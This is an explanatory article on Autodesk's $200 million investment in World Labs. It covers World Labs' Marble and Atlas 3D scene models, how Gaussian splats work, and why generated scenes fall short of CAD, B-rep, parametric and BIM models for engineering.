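# Autodesk's $200 million investment in World Labs

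## Autodesk, World Labs and the February 2026 investment

On 18 February 2026, the design-software company Autodesk announced that it had invested $200 million in World Labs, a San Francisco startup that builds AI models for generating and reconstructing three-dimensional scenes. The investment was a fifth of a $1 billion funding round, and Autodesk also became an adviser to the startup. The chipmaker AMD bought World Labs that autumn.

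Autodesk and World Labs both work in 3D, but most of Autodesk's customers need exact dimensions, while World Labs' first product makes scenes for people to look at and move through. A major question about the deal is how much such scenes can help someone who designs bridges or machine parts.

### What Autodesk sells

Autodesk's oldest famous product is AutoCAD. CAD stands for computer-aided design, which means using software to draw and model objects and buildings with exact dimensions. A CAD file records the length of a wall in millimetres, so a builder can order materials from that number, and an engineer who opens the file a year later will find the same number. A paint program stores the wall only as coloured pixels, with no record of its actual length.

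Autodesk's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the US securities regulator, groups its products by industry. The main program for buildings and infrastructure is Revit, which architects and engineers use to create a building information model (BIM), a model made up of known objects, such as walls and doors, with properties and relations. Civil 3D is a similar program for land development and other civil engineering, and it updates the drawings when the design changes. Autodesk also sells these customers software for managing projects. Build tracks documents, quality and safety on the construction site, BuildingConnected handles subcontractors' bids, and Tandem gives the owner of a finished building a "digital twin", a digital copy that draws data from the building's systems.

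Manufacturers buy Inventor for mechanical design, and Fusion, which combines CAD with tools for simulating parts and planning how machines will make them. Film studios and game developers buy Maya and 3ds Max for modelling, animation and rendering. People use AutoCAD for drafting in construction, manufacturing and plant design, and Autodesk reports AutoCAD sales separately.

These businesses differ a great deal in size. The full-year figures in Autodesk's results release, which Barchart reproduced, add up to $7.2 billion:

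| Product family | Revenue, year to 31 January 2026 | Share of total (rounded) | Growth on the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture, engineering, construction and operations | $3,583 million | 50% | 22% |
| AutoCAD and AutoCAD LT | $1,787 million | 25% | 14% |
| Manufacturing | $1,379 million | 19% | 16% |
| Media and entertainment | $332 million | 5% | 5% |
| Other | $125 million | 2% | 6% |

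Film and games, arguably the business closest to what World Labs makes, is the smallest and slowest-growing of the four named families. The other three, where dimensions usually have to be right, bring in about 94% of revenue. More recent numbers are similar. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Autodesk Q3 2027* (2026) gives total revenue of $2.16 billion for the quarter to October 2026, of which architecture, engineering and construction supplied $1.097 billion. To matter much to Autodesk's income, World Labs' technology would therefore have to be useful to people who build things, not only to animators.

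Autodesk develops most of its software in-house and also acquires or licenses technology from other firms. It instead bought a minority stake in World Labs, a research company.

### World Labs and spatial intelligence

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, founded World Labs in early 2024 with Justin Johnson, Christoph Lassner and Ben Mildenhall. PYMNTS's *World Labs Raises $230 Million to Build Spatially Intelligent AI* describes her three co-founders as computer vision and graphics technologists. Li is known largely for ImageNet, a very large database of labelled images that helped make modern deep learning possible.

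World Labs launched publicly on 13 September 2024, having raised $230 million. According to Reuters' *'AI godmother' Fei-Fei Li raises $230 million to launch AI startup* (2024), the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz, New Enterprise Associates and Radical Ventures co-led the funding, and the investment arms of AMD, Intel and Nvidia also invested. World Labs declined to give a valuation, but Silicon UK's *Pioneering Researcher Raises $230m For ‘Spatial’ AI Start-Up* cites press reports that valued it at more than $1 billion after two rounds of funding.

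The pitch to those first investors was that language covers only part of how people think. Casado and Wang (2024) made this argument for Andreessen Horowitz in *What's In a World?*, writing that humans come to understand the physical world through space long before they have words for it, so software that handles only words leaves out a great deal.

World Labs uses the term "spatial intelligence" for the ability to perceive, generate and reason about 3D space. In the November 2025 essay *From Words to Worlds*, Li gives the everyday example of parking a car. The driver imagines the gap between bumper and kerb narrowing and stops in time, without putting any of it into words. A world model is an AI model that represents an environment so that it can generate, reconstruct or simulate it. Li writes that such a model should generate scenes with consistent geometry and physics, accept many kinds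 of input, such as text, images, video or gestures, and predict the scene's next state when given an action. In the parking example, the model would build the street from a single photograph, keep the kerb in the same place when the viewer looks away and back, and close the gap by half a metre when the car reverses by half a metre.

Large language models, the kind of system behind most chatbots, learn mainly from text. World models learn from data such as video of the physical world (Oreskovic, 2026, *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li*). Li argued in the same essay that this difference showed in practice. She wrote that the best language models with vision rarely beat chance at estimating distance, orientation and size, and that AI-generated video often lost coherence after a few seconds. Li was making the case for a company she founded, and she was describing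 the models of 2025.

"World model" is also a loose term. Li notes that current methods range from abstract reasoning models to video generators, and World Labs' competitors use the term for their own work. CGTN lists Google DeepMind, whose Genie models generate and simulate 3D environments, and AMI Labs, the startup of Meta's former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun. World Labs' output is mostly 3D scenes. Its first product, Marble, uses text, images or video to make persistent scenes, which stay the same as the viewer moves around. Li called it "only our first step" towards a model with all three abilities.

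### The announcement

Autodesk's chief executive, Andrew Anagnost, announced the investment in a post on the company's news site at 14:02 GMT on 18 February. Autodesk (2026) called it a strategic investment, meaning a minority stake that a company buys for business reasons as well as financial return. Anagnost gave the business reason as "physical-world AI", Autodesk's name for AI that works with geometry, materials, physics and time as well as text. The adviser role came with a promise of close collaboration "at the research and model level", but Anagnost did not name a product or a release date.

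World Labs put out a much shorter notice the same day. World Labs (2026) said that it had raised $1 billion in new funding and named six of the investors:

- AMD and Nvidia, rival makers of the chips that run AI models, both of which had backed the startup in 2024
- Autodesk
- Emerson Collective, the investment and philanthropic company of Laurene Powell Jobs
- Fidelity Management & Research Company, a large American fund manager
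- Sea, a Singapore company in online shopping and games

The list in World Labs' notice ends with "among others". The Decoder's *Fei-Fei Li's World Labs raises one billion dollars for "spatial intelligence"* and *Autodesk makes $200m investment in World Labs*, from the design-trade site Architosh, add a seventh investor, Andreessen Horowitz. This is plausible because the firm helped to lead the 2024 funding, but the notice does not name it. AMD's part is more certain, because AMD's *Investing in World Labs* (2026) confirmed in March that the company's venture arm had invested in the latest financing.

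Andy Lopez, an Autodesk spokesman, told Construction Dive that the investment was the company's largest ever in a startup. That record excludes acquisitions of whole companies, such as the maintenance-software maker MaintainX. The $200 million equaled roughly ten days of Autodesk's revenue in the fiscal year that had just ended. The investment came less than four weeks after Autodesk said, on 22 January, that it would lay off about 7% of its staff, around 1,000 people, with the customer-facing sales teams hit hardest.

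World Labs described the $1 billion as "new funding", but Construction Dive reported it as the company's total funding after the round. SiliconANGLE's *World Labs closes $1B investment backed by Nvidia, AMD and Autodesk* (2026) puts the money raised before the round at about $230 million, which makes the total about $1.23 billion.

Autodesk disclosed the $200 million figure in the headline of Anagnost's post. Bloomberg reported the same amount, and The Decoder cited Bloomberg. World Labs named Autodesk as an investor but did not say how much it had paid. It also gave no valuation for itself, as in 2024. The only valuation in public reports was about $5 billion, from an earlier Bloomberg report on talks with investors. Neither company said what percentage of World Labs Autodesk had bought, and outsiders could not calculate it from the $200 million without a confirmed valuation.

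### Timeline, 2024 to December 2026

- Early 2024: Li, Johnson, Lassner and Mildenhall found World Labs.
- 13 September 2024: World Labs comes out in public with $230 million.
- 2 December 2024: the company shows its first explorable 3D scenes, the earliest of the releases here that come from World Labs' *Research & Insights*.
- 16 October 2025: World Labs previews RTFM, a research model that generates video in real time as the user interacts with it.
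- 12 November 2025: Marble opens to everyone.
- 18 February 2026: Autodesk announces its $200 million investment, and World Labs its $1 billion round.
- July 2026: World Labs buys SceniX, a company that works on simulation for training robots. Li, Li and Casado (2026), in *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics*, discuss the reasons.
- September 2026: World Labs introduces Atlas, its next model, which it releases in November.
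- 28 September 2026: AMD agrees to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion, all in stock.
- 16 November 2026: AMD says that the purchase is complete, as EconoTimes' *AMD Completes World Labs Acquisition, Expanding Its AI Research Team* (2026) reported that day, and Li becomes AMD's chief scientist.
- December 2026: World Labs is part of AMD. Its researchers are to continue their work on models and to advise on AMD's future hardware, under the plan that Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026) describes.

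## What World Labs' models produce

Marble, the model World Labs was selling when Autodesk invested, and Atlas, a later model, can both output a scene as Gaussian splats. These are soft, coloured 3D blobs that look like solid objects when millions of them overlap.

### Gaussian splats

Kerbl, Kopanas and colleagues (2023), in *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering*, introduced the form of the technique that most people now mean by the name. They wanted to turn a set of photographs of a real place into a scene that a viewer could move through at video speed. Each splat in their method stores:

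- a position, which is three coordinates for the centre
- a size and orientation, which are three lengths and a rotation, so a splat can be a round ball, a flat disc or a thin needle
- an opacity, from 0 (invisible) to just under 1 (solid)
- a colour that can change with the viewing direction, so a polished table can shine from one side only

That comes to 59 numbers per splat, 48 of them for colour. The blob has no hard edge. It is densest at its centre and fades outwards along a bell curve, so that at a point x, measured from the centre, its strength is

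G(x) = exp(−½ xᵀ Σ⁻¹ x)

The covariance matrix Σ combines the size and orientation. G is 1 at the centre, about 0.61 at one standard deviation, and about 0.01 at three.

To draw the scene from a chosen viewpoint, the software flattens each visible splat onto the screen, where the 3D blob becomes a soft 2D ellipse. It divides the screen into tiles of 16 by 16 pixels, sorts the splats by distance from the camera, and goes through the sorted list for each pixel, nearest splat first. Every splat adds some of its own colour and blocks part of whatever lies behind it. Let c be a splat's colour, and let α be its stored opacity multiplied by its strength at that pixel. The pixel's final colour is then

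C = c₁α₁ + c₂α₂(1 − α₁) + c₃α₃(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) + …

Suppose a red splat lies in front of a blue one. The red splat has an opacity of 0.8, and the pixel is slightly off its centre, where its strength is 0.75, so α₁ = 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The blue splat has an opacity of 0.5 and is centred on the pixel, so α₂ = 0.5. Red supplies 0.6 of the pixel's colour. Blue supplies half of the remaining 0.4, or 0.2, and the background supplies the last 0.2. If the viewer walks round to the other side and the α values stay the same, blue is in front and supplies 0.5, while red supplies 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the pixel is now more blue than red. The software stops working on a pixel once the splats in front supply nearly all of its colour, so it can skip whatever lies behind a solid wall.

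Kerbl and colleagues find the right splats by repeated correction. Standard software first works out where each camera stood and produces a sparse cloud of points. The program puts a splat on every point, renders the scene from one of the camera positions, compares the result with the real photograph, and adjusts the splats slightly to shrink the difference. Every 100 rounds it copies small splats where detail is missing, splits large ones that cover too much, and deletes those that have become almost transparent. After 30,000 rounds, or roughly 35 to 45 minutes, a real scene held between 1 and 5 million splats and ran at more than 130 frames a second. The best earlier method needed 48 hours of training and about ten seconds per frame for pictures of similar quality.

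That earlier method was one of the neural radiance fields, or NeRFs, which store a scene in a neural network and query the network many times for every pixel. Ben Mildenhall, one of World Labs' founders, was the lead author of the original NeRF paper. Another founder, Christoph Lassner, co-wrote Pulsar, a fast sphere renderer that inspired the renderer in Kerbl and colleagues' system.

The program corrects a scene by comparing rendered images with photographs. Kerbl and colleagues also scored the finished scenes this way, using every eighth photograph, which they had kept out of training. This matters to an engineer because a splat can sit in the wrong place and remain there as long as it looks right from where the cameras were. The paper describes stray "floaters" that collect close to the cameras. A wall in such a scene is a dense layer of overlapping blobs. Nothing in the file marks it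 as a wall or gives its thickness, while an engineering model stores exact faces and edges.

### Marble

Kerbl and colleagues' method needs photographs from many angles, but Marble can start from one sentence because a trained generative model supplies everything the input leaves out.

World Labs' *Marble* (2025), the post announcing the product's general release, lists text, images, video and rough 3D layouts as inputs. One sample prompt asks for a hobbit's kitchen full of woven baskets and copper kettles, in pale-blue daylight. It doesn't specify where the window is or what shape the ceiling has, so Marble has to fill in those details. World Labs acknowledged this and offered more detailed inputs as the remedy. Users can supply separate pictures of the front, back and sides of a scene for Marble to join up, or a few photographs or a short video of a real place. For real places, World Labs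 promised only that the result would have "elements of the real-world space", not that it would be an accurate copy.

Chisel is the tool closest to how a designer works. The user blocks out a scene with boxes and planes, or imports existing 3D objects, and then writes a prompt that describes the style. The same arrangement of walls can become a Scandinavian guesthouse bedroom or something in a completely different style, depending on the prompt. World Labs introduced Chisel for people who need control over the exact sizes and positions of objects, and labelled it experimental. The control applies to the rough layout, and Marble then generates the detailed surfaces and restyles imported objects to match the prompt. World Labs published no figures for how closely the finished room follows the boxes.

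Users can also change a scene after Marble has made it. Edits range from removing one object to turning all the kitchen counters to black granite, or replacing the back wall of a hall with a stage and its tables with benches. To enlarge a scene, the user selects a region and Marble generates more of it. World Labs also recommends this for repairs, since the far corner of a room or the back of a table often comes out less crisp than the middle of the scene, and some outlying regions break down into visual errors. For very large spaces, a composer mode lets the user place several finished scenes side by side. UploadVR's *Marble Turns An Image Into A WebXR Volumetric Scene In Minutes* reports that basic generation was free, while Chisel, video input and multiple images required a $20-a-month subscription.

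Marble can export a finished scene in several forms. Apart from splats, the main one is a mesh, a surface made of flat polygons. 3D models in games and film are usually meshes. The splat counts below come from *World Labs Formally Launches Marble, A Generative World Model*, an article on the trade site Radiancefields.com, and the triangle counts come from World Labs' documentation.

| Export | Contents | Use |
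|---|---|---|
| Full splats | 2 million splats | Best visual quality |
| Light splats | 500,000 splats | Smooth playback in real time |
| Collider mesh | 100,000 to 200,000 triangles | Rough physics, such as stopping a game character at a wall |
| High-quality mesh | About 600,000 triangles with image textures, or about 1 million with colours stored at the corners | Standard 3D software |
| Video | Frames along a chosen camera path | Sharing and film work |

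World Labs calls splats the highest-fidelity version of a Marble scene, and the high-quality mesh is meant to match them. Conversion to that mesh takes up to an hour according to the documentation, or multiple hours according to UploadVR. Marble can also "enhance" a video by adding moving smoke, flames or water, but the 3D scene itself stays still.

In January 2026, before Autodesk's investment, World Labs extended Marble beyond its website by opening it to other companies' software. According to *Announcing the World API*, that software could send in text, images or video and get back a complete 3D scene, so a design program could in principle have called Marble from a menu. In April World Labs released Marble 1.1, with better lighting and larger scenes, according to Product Hunt's *Marble by World Labs*. That month it also released Spark 2.0, an update to its free software for showing splats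 in a web browser. World Labs described Spark 2.0 as a streaming system with "level of detail", a standard graphics technique that draws distant parts of a scene more coarsely, so that a browser can open a scene too large to load all at once.

### How Atlas works

World Labs introduced Atlas on 1 September 2026 and opened it to selected partners. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes the model as a "multimodal autoregressive diffusion transformer" trained from scratch on text, images, video and 3D data.

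"Multimodal" means that Atlas handles several types of data, currently text, images, camera poses and depth maps. A camera pose is the position and direction of a camera, and a depth map records how far away the surface is at each pixel. Atlas treats a video as a sequence of images. Every image and depth map comes with a camera pose, which gives its location in space.

"Autoregressive" means that Atlas produces its output one element at a time and bases each element on everything that came before. Chatbots write text the same way, word by word, but in Atlas an element may be a whole image.

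Atlas makes each of those images by diffusion, which starts with random noise and removes it in steps until a picture remains. More steps give a better picture but take longer, so World Labs can trade quality for speed without retraining the model.

A "transformer" is the type of neural network behind large language models. It relates each element of its input to the others, and most of its computation is multiplying large matrices, which modern AI chips do quickly. Atlas uses the same design, so World Labs can reuse many of the methods other companies have developed for running language models cheaply.

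Given one photograph of a kitchen, Atlas can generate a view of the room from two metres further left. The sequence it works from starts with the photograph and its camera pose, followed by the new pose. The generated picture is then added to the sequence, so the next view has to agree with both pictures. World Labs calls this growing collection of located pictures a "spatial context". It allows Atlas to keep a room consistent without first building a 3D model. In the Hacker News discussion that johnsutor (2026) started on the day of the announcement, someone asked whether a generated chair would still be there after the viewer turned away and back. A World Labs cofounder replied that this kind of consistency had been one of the main goals.

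The context has a limited length, like a chatbot's. The Atlas project lead wrote in the same discussion that carefully choosing which pictures to keep in it could greatly extend what the model can cover, perhaps even to the whole world. World Labs has not demonstrated anything close to that size.

### Camera control

Atlas can generate up to a minute of video at 1440p, a resolution somewhat above full HD. The user sets the camera's path exactly. For World Labs' one-minute example, its staff placed seven unrelated images at different points in space and drew a path connecting them, and Atlas generated the parts in between. In similar demonstrations, the model filled the gaps with doorways, hallways and nooks.

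World Labs compared Atlas's camera control with that of five other video models. Each model received one image and a sequence of one to three camera movements, and outside raters chose the video that followed the movements better. They preferred Atlas to MiniMax H3 in 75% of votes, to Gemini Omni Flash in 81%, to Happy Horse 1.1 in 86%, to FLUX 3 in 93% and to Seedance 2.5 in 94%.

Atlas had an advantage in the comparison because it received the camera path as numbers. World Labs described the path to the other models in words, and acknowledged that more elaborate prompts might have helped some of them. The result is still useful to anyone who needs a particular shot, because those models do not accept numerical camera input. But the raters judged only how well each video followed the path, so their votes are weak evidence of whether the rooms in the videos had the right shape.

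### Reconstructing real places

Reconstruction is the part of Atlas most relevant to construction and engineering, since those users often start with a place that already exists. Atlas accepts anywhere from one photograph to more than a hundred. In a World Labs example, Atlas turns one ground-level photograph of a garden into an aerial view in which the garden is accurate but everything around it is made up. Adding a second photograph corrects the cottage next door, and a third corrects the main house. In a larger example, Atlas generated flights over Stanford University's Main Quad from between two and 25 ground-level photographs.

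The output can be new images or explicit 3D. Michael Rubloff, who runs Radiancefields.com, explains how Atlas produces 3D in *World Labs Announces New World Model, Atlas*. The model estimates a cloud of points from the images, then fills the gaps to make a complete splat scene that a user's own device can display.

World Labs measured the accuracy of Atlas's geometry on seven public datasets. Atlas received images with their camera poses and had to predict the 3D point behind every pixel. The score is the average error relative to the true value, so lower is better. World Labs compared Atlas with five recent open-source models that specialise in reconstruction. The field is competitive. *VGGT-Ω* (2026), for example, describes a specialist model trained partly on 18 million unlabelled videos. Its accuracy kept improving as its developers enlarged it from 0.5 to 10 billion parameters. The table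 gives World Labs' figures as percentages.

| Dataset | Type of scene | Atlas | Best of the five rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTU | Small objects in a laboratory | 0.86% | 0.97% |
| ETH3D | Buildings, indoors and outdoors | 0.93% | 1.14% |
| KITTI | Streets, seen from a car | 6.00% | 6.02% |
| NRGBD | Computer-generated rooms | 0.65% | 1.05% |
| 7-Scenes | Real rooms | 3.78% | 3.93% |
| Tanks and Temples (T&T) | Large objects and buildings | 4.24% | 4.02% |
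| ScanNet | Real rooms | 1.24% | 1.57% |
| Average | | 2.53% | 2.87% |

Atlas has the lowest average, about 12% below the best single rival. Its lead is clear on the computer-generated rooms and ScanNet but close to zero on the street scenes, and one of the specialists did better on Tanks and Temples. This is a strong result for a general model that also generates video.

The results are less accurate than a survey. At the average error of 2.5%, a point four metres from the camera would be off by about 10 centimetres. In ScanNet's rooms, the error at the same distance would be about 5 centimetres, and in the street scenes a kerb 20 metres away would be off by 1.2 metres. Errors of that size hardly matter for a film set or a first look at a site, but they are too large for ordering a window.

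World Labs ran all of these tests itself, re-running those of the rival models so that every model faced the same conditions. Rubloff notes that the September announcement came without a research paper, model card or code. Without these, outsiders cannot easily repeat the measurements, though they can check the general impression by using Atlas.

### The November release

Atlas became generally available on 12 November 2026. World Labs' home page lists the tools that came with it:

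- Viewfinder reconstructs a scene from photographs or generated images, and lets the user look at it from new positions and render camera paths.
- Chisel, carried over from Marble, builds a scene from a rough layout.
- Splats to Mesh converts a splat scene into polygons for games and other interactive uses.
- Relight changes the lighting of a splat scene.
- A developer interface connects Atlas to other software.

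Relighting and mesh conversion address two common complaints about splats. A splat scanned from a photograph stores the light of that moment in its colour, so a kitchen photographed at noon keeps its noon lighting. Splats also lack a solid surface, which is a problem for games. In the September discussion, a commenter called Atlas "completely useless" for laying out game levels because a character would have nothing to collide with. Marble already had a collider mesh by then, and Splats to Mesh extends the idea to Atlas.

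World Labs had released a real-time version a week earlier. World Labs' *Frameboy* (2026) demonstrates a user steering the camera while Atlas generates the view at up to 15 frames a second. Chips in a data centre produce the images and stream them to the user's browser. Atlas ordinarily can take from tens of seconds to several minutes to produce a video, and World Labs argues that such waits make people cautious about trying ideas. Its examples of what someone might explore include a film location and progress on a construction site. Viewfinder includes the same real-time mode.

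### Three things called world models

Atlas can produce a lasting 3D scene or a stream of video. Companies sell both under the name "world model", but only the scene gives the buyer a 3D file to keep.

Marble generates persistent 3D scenes and saves each one as a file of splats. Without running the model again, the user can measure the distance between two splats, open the file in other software, or return to the same scene a year later.

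Google's Genie generates interactive video. In Google Labs' *Project Genie*, a research prototype, the software creates the surroundings as the user walks, rides, flies or drives. Odyssey-2 Pro, from the startup Odyssey, is similar. eWeek's *World Models Just Got Their GPT-2 Moment* describes it streaming video at 22 frames a second for minutes at a time, and changing the scene when the user types that a kitten appears. World Labs has also built a model of this type, which *RTFM* (2025) describes as a research preview that ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip and used no explicit 3D. These systems handle movement and unexpected changes well, but they produce pictures, so someone who wants a 3D model has to reconstruct it from the frames.

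Other researchers want world models for planning, which may not require pictures. The best-known example is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which Yann LeCun has championed. Such a model compresses what a camera sees into a list of numbers and predicts how those numbers would change after a given action, so it would give an architect nothing to look at. A robot picking up a cup can use these predictions to compare several possible arm movements and choose the one whose predicted outcome is closest to "cup in hand". The model can ignore the pattern on the wallpaper, since it has no effect on the cup.

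World Labs divides the field by purpose into renderers that show a world, simulators that predict how it responds to actions, and planners that choose actions. In the September discussion, the company's cofounder placed Atlas between renderer and simulator. He also said that Google's Genie 3 takes keyboard commands and returns only pixels, while Atlas takes exact camera poses and can return 3D. Although he was describing a competitor, these differences are real, and they favour Atlas for design work.

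### Invented areas, scale and physics

Atlas generates the parts of a scene that a photograph doesn't show. In one World Labs demonstration, it generates the back of a robot from a picture of its front and puts a lawn beside a swimming pool because a lawn is likely there. This is useful for a film set but dangerous in a record of an existing building, because a generated wall looks as convincing as a photographed one.

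Atlas can partly avoid this problem. The cofounder said the model can also run in a mode that predicts depth only for pixels in the input images and adds nothing the cameras did not see. The result has holes, which show where more photographs are needed. Users who want a complete scene have to accept some invented content, although more pictures reduce it.

Photographs alone can establish a scene's proportions but not its absolute size. If a room, everything in it and the distances between the camera positions were all twice as large, every photograph would look the same. A trained model can estimate the scale from familiar objects such as doors and chairs, but their sizes vary. World Labs' reconstruction test supplied the camera poses along with the images. With a handful of phone pictures, software usually has to work out the poses from the images themselves. The published error figures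 therefore do not show how inaccurate the overall size of a casually photographed room might be. Measuring one length, such as the width of a door, would let the user correct the scale, but not distortions in shape such as a wall that Atlas had bent.

A commenter in the September discussion asked whether, "when accuracy is needed", Atlas could replace photogrammetry, the established method of measuring objects from overlapping photographs. Another user reported that a drum set and a vending machine in the demonstrations looked like flat cut-outs that could not be examined from other angles. Nobody replied to either comment, and the second is one person's impression of a web demo.

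Physics is the largest gap. None of the 59 numbers in a standard splat records weight, stiffness or material, so a steel beam and a cardboard one painted grey can have identical splats. Movement is also limited. In September 2025 World Labs said its scenes would disappoint selfie takers and pet owners "for now". A year later a commenter noticed that time seemed to stop in Atlas's videos whenever the camera moved. The cofounder pointed to a few counterexamples, such as moving cars in a New York made of candy, and said the company planned to improve this.

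World Labs has done the most with physics in its robotics work. It reconstructed two large environments, each from 24 frames of phone video, and Atlas generated the images and depth readings that a robot's cameras would record as it moved through them. For object-handling tasks, the company showed simulations with rigid, jointed and soft items. It says that Atlas "aids in" building these simulations, which suggests that other software supplies at least some of the physics. Compared with Autodesk's idea of physical-world AI, Atlas approximates geometry well but represents time only to a limited extent. A structural engineer would still need another source for materials and loads.

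## How a generated scene differs from a design model

An architect can load the mesh of a Marble room into other 3D software, but the mesh contains no wall or door objects to edit. The file describes how the room looks. Revit and Fusion work on files that also record exact sizes, what each part is, and how a change to one part should affect the others.

A small alteration to a building shows the difference. A room is 4 metres long and 2.7 metres high. One of its long walls is 150 mm thick and has a door 900 mm wide and 2,100 mm high, 600 mm from the left-hand corner. The owner wants a cupboard in that corner, so the architect has to move the door 300 mm to the right. The opening will then run from 900 to 1,800 mm along the wall. There is a light switch at 1,650 mm, so the architect has to move that too.

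### Splat scenes

A standard splat file doesn't group splats into objects, so the user first has to select the ones that look like the door. The selection has no clean edge because some of the soft splats along the frame also colour the wall. Moving the selected splats leaves a 300 mm gap on the left, where the scene has no wall. On the right, the door overlaps wall splats that the user has to delete. The frame's shadow stays where it was because it is part of the wall's colour.

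The distance is uncertain too. If the model made the room 5% too large, a 300 mm shift in the file corresponds to about 286 mm in the real building.

A Marble user would more likely edit the scene with a prompt, or move the door in a Chisel layout and generate the room again. Either is quicker and probably looks better. But the finished scene still doesn't store the door's position, so the architect can only measure between two splats and compare the result with the 900 mm on the drawing. The wall has no volume either, because overlapping splats have no definite inside.

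### Meshes

A mesh stores a list of corner points, each with three coordinates, and a list of flat polygons, usually triangles, that connect them. It may also store colours, or images to paint onto the surface.

If the surface is closed, software can calculate the volume inside it. It joins each triangle to the origin to make a thin pyramid, and adds up the pyramids' volumes, some positive and some negative:

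V = ⅙ Σ a · (b × c)

Here a, b and c are the corners of one triangle, always listed anticlockwise as seen from outside. A mesh based on pictures taken indoors covers only the inner face of each wall. If someone closed the gaps in the mesh, it would give the volume of air in the room, but not the volume of brick in the walls.

Flat polygons can only approximate a curve. A round hole 20 mm across, drawn with 32 flat strips, departs from the true circle by up to 0.05 mm. Nobody would notice this in a film, but a close bearing fit may allow only about 0.02 mm. Using more strips reduces the error but makes the file larger.

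In a hand-built mesh, a door is often a separate object that is easy to move, although the hole in the wall doesn't move with it. A mesh converted from splats, such as one made with World Labs' Splats to Mesh tool, is more likely to be one continuous surface. In that case, dragging the door's corner points sideways stretches the triangles on one side of the door and folds those on the other side over each other. The user then has to rebuild and repaint the wall on both sides.

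### Boundary representations

A boundary representation, or B-rep, describes a solid exactly by its faces, edges and corners. Its geometry gives each face a mathematical surface, such as a plane or a cylinder, and each edge a curve. Its topology records which edges surround each face and which corners lie at the ends of each edge. In a valid solid, every edge borders exactly two faces.

The example wall, whose doorway reaches the floor, has 10 faces, 24 edges and 16 corners. Its volume is (4 × 2.7 − 0.9 × 2.1) × 0.15 = 1.3365 cubic metres. The shape alone doesn't identify the material, but if the wall is brick, at roughly 1,900 kg per cubic metre, it weighs about 2.5 tonnes.

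To move the doorway, the architect selects the faces on its two sides and shifts them by 300 mm. The software then recalculates the edges of every neighbouring face. The result is exact, and the volume stays the same. The door is a separate solid, so the architect has to remember to move it as well.

A B-rep also gives an engineer somewhere to attach a tolerance, the amount a finished part may differ from its nominal size. A bearing hole is one cylindrical face, or two halves in some software, so a note of "±0.01 mm" can refer to it, whereas in a mesh the same hole is a ring of unrelated strips.

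### Parametric models

A parametric model stores a design as dimensions and rules, usually with an ordered list of operations. The software calculates the B-rep from them, and Fusion keeps both. For the example wall, the operations might be drawing a rectangle of 4,000 by 2,700 mm, thickening it by 150 mm, drawing the doorway on the front, and cutting it through the wall.

The doorway's four corners have two coordinates each, so the drawing starts with eight unknowns. Making two sides horizontal and two vertical removes four of them. The width, the height, the distance from the left-hand corner and the rule that the doorway stands on the floor remove the other four. Engineers call such a drawing fully constrained, because nothing in it can move unless someone changes a number. If d is the distance from the corner and w is the width, the doorway's left and right edges are at

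x₁ = d and x₂ = d + w

The architect changes d from 600 to 900. The software works out edges at 900 and 1,800 mm and cuts the wall again.

This depends on having the right rules. If nobody fixed the width, the software might leave the right edge at 1,500 mm and shrink the door to 600 mm. Too many rules cause trouble too. If someone had also fixed the distance from the doorway to the right-hand corner at its old value of 2,500 mm, the new dimensions would add up to 900 + 900 + 2,500 = 4,300 mm on a 4,000 mm wall, and the software would report a conflict. Engineers use the term "design intent" for what the designer meant to keep fixed and what they meant to leave adjustable.

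### Building information models

The objects in a building information model (BIM) are often parametric. A door, for example, has a width, a fire rating, a product code and a wall it belongs to. Industry Foundation Classes (IFC), the open file format for exchanging BIMs, records that an opening cuts the wall and that the door fills the opening.

When the architect moves the door in Revit, the opening moves with it and the plans and elevations update. The model can still list the wall's area as 8.91 square metres, so at a hypothetical £120 per square metre its cost stays at £1,069. Clash-checking software can find that the doorway now runs through the light switch, because the switch is an object with its own position, whereas in the splat scene it was a few white blobs.

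These relations extend beyond a single wall. In *Autodesk's journey to AI*, the journalist Martyn Day describes a wall that belongs to a room, on a certain level, within a fire compartment, and that affects quantities, costs and many later decisions. He calls BIM "geometry with meaning, relationships and downstream consequences". A BIM can mark a wall as load-bearing, but an engineer still has to calculate whether the beam above the moved doorway will hold up the floor.

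| Form | Volume of the wall | Tolerance | Load and cost | Which wall the door belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splat scene | No | No | No | No |
| Mesh | If closed, and approximate for curves | No | Only after someone adds materials, loads and prices | Not normally |
| B-rep | Exact | As a note on a face | Needs the same additions | Not normally |
| Parametric model | Exact, and recalculated after each change | As a note on a dimension or face | Needs the same additions | Only that the cut depends on the wall |
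| BIM | Yes, for each object | Seldom recorded | Quantities directly, loads through structural analysis | Yes |

### What each conversion has to recover

Software routinely turns a building information model (BIM) into a mesh and a mesh into a picture, because each step only discards information. Reversing either step requires recovering that information or making it up.

From splats to a mesh, the software has to decide where the surface lies inside a fuzzy layer of blobs.

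To convert a mesh to a B-rep, software has to identify which triangles belong to the same flat wall and calculate the wall's exact plane. A real plaster wall bulges by a few millimetres, and the reconstruction adds further errors. Even Atlas's error in the ScanNet rooms, about 50 mm at four metres, is a sixth of the distance the architect wants to move the door. The software also needs to locate the far side of the wall, but from indoors the wall's thickness may be visible only at an open doorway.

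Converting a B-rep to a parametric model requires design intent, which the B-rep doesn't record. The old doorway was 600 mm from the left-hand corner and 2,500 mm from the right-hand one. Either distance describes the finished room, but if the owner later lengthens the wall, the door's position depends on which distance is kept fixed. Day calls rebuilding an editable history from finished geometry one of the hardest problems in the field.

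A building information model (BIM) also needs labels and relations. An AI model can probably recognise a door in a picture and identify which wall it is in. The picture doesn't show the fire rating or a pipe behind the plaster, so that information has to come from documents or from someone opening up the wall.

AEC Magazine's *Autodesk’s $200m bet on spatial AI* calls the distance between Marble's scenes and useful help for a structural engineer "considerable", and that seems right. Atlas has since improved the geometry, which helps with the first two conversions but does little for design intent or hidden properties.

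### Neural CAD

Autodesk's own AI models avoid most of these conversions by generating design geometry from the start. The company announced two such models, called neural CAD, at its Autodesk University conference in September 2025. According to Autodesk's *The evolution of creative expression* (2025), "neural CAD for geometry" creates CAD objects from a text prompt and is meant for Fusion, while "neural CAD for buildings" turns early concepts into more detailed layouts in Forma, Autodesk's cloud software for building design.

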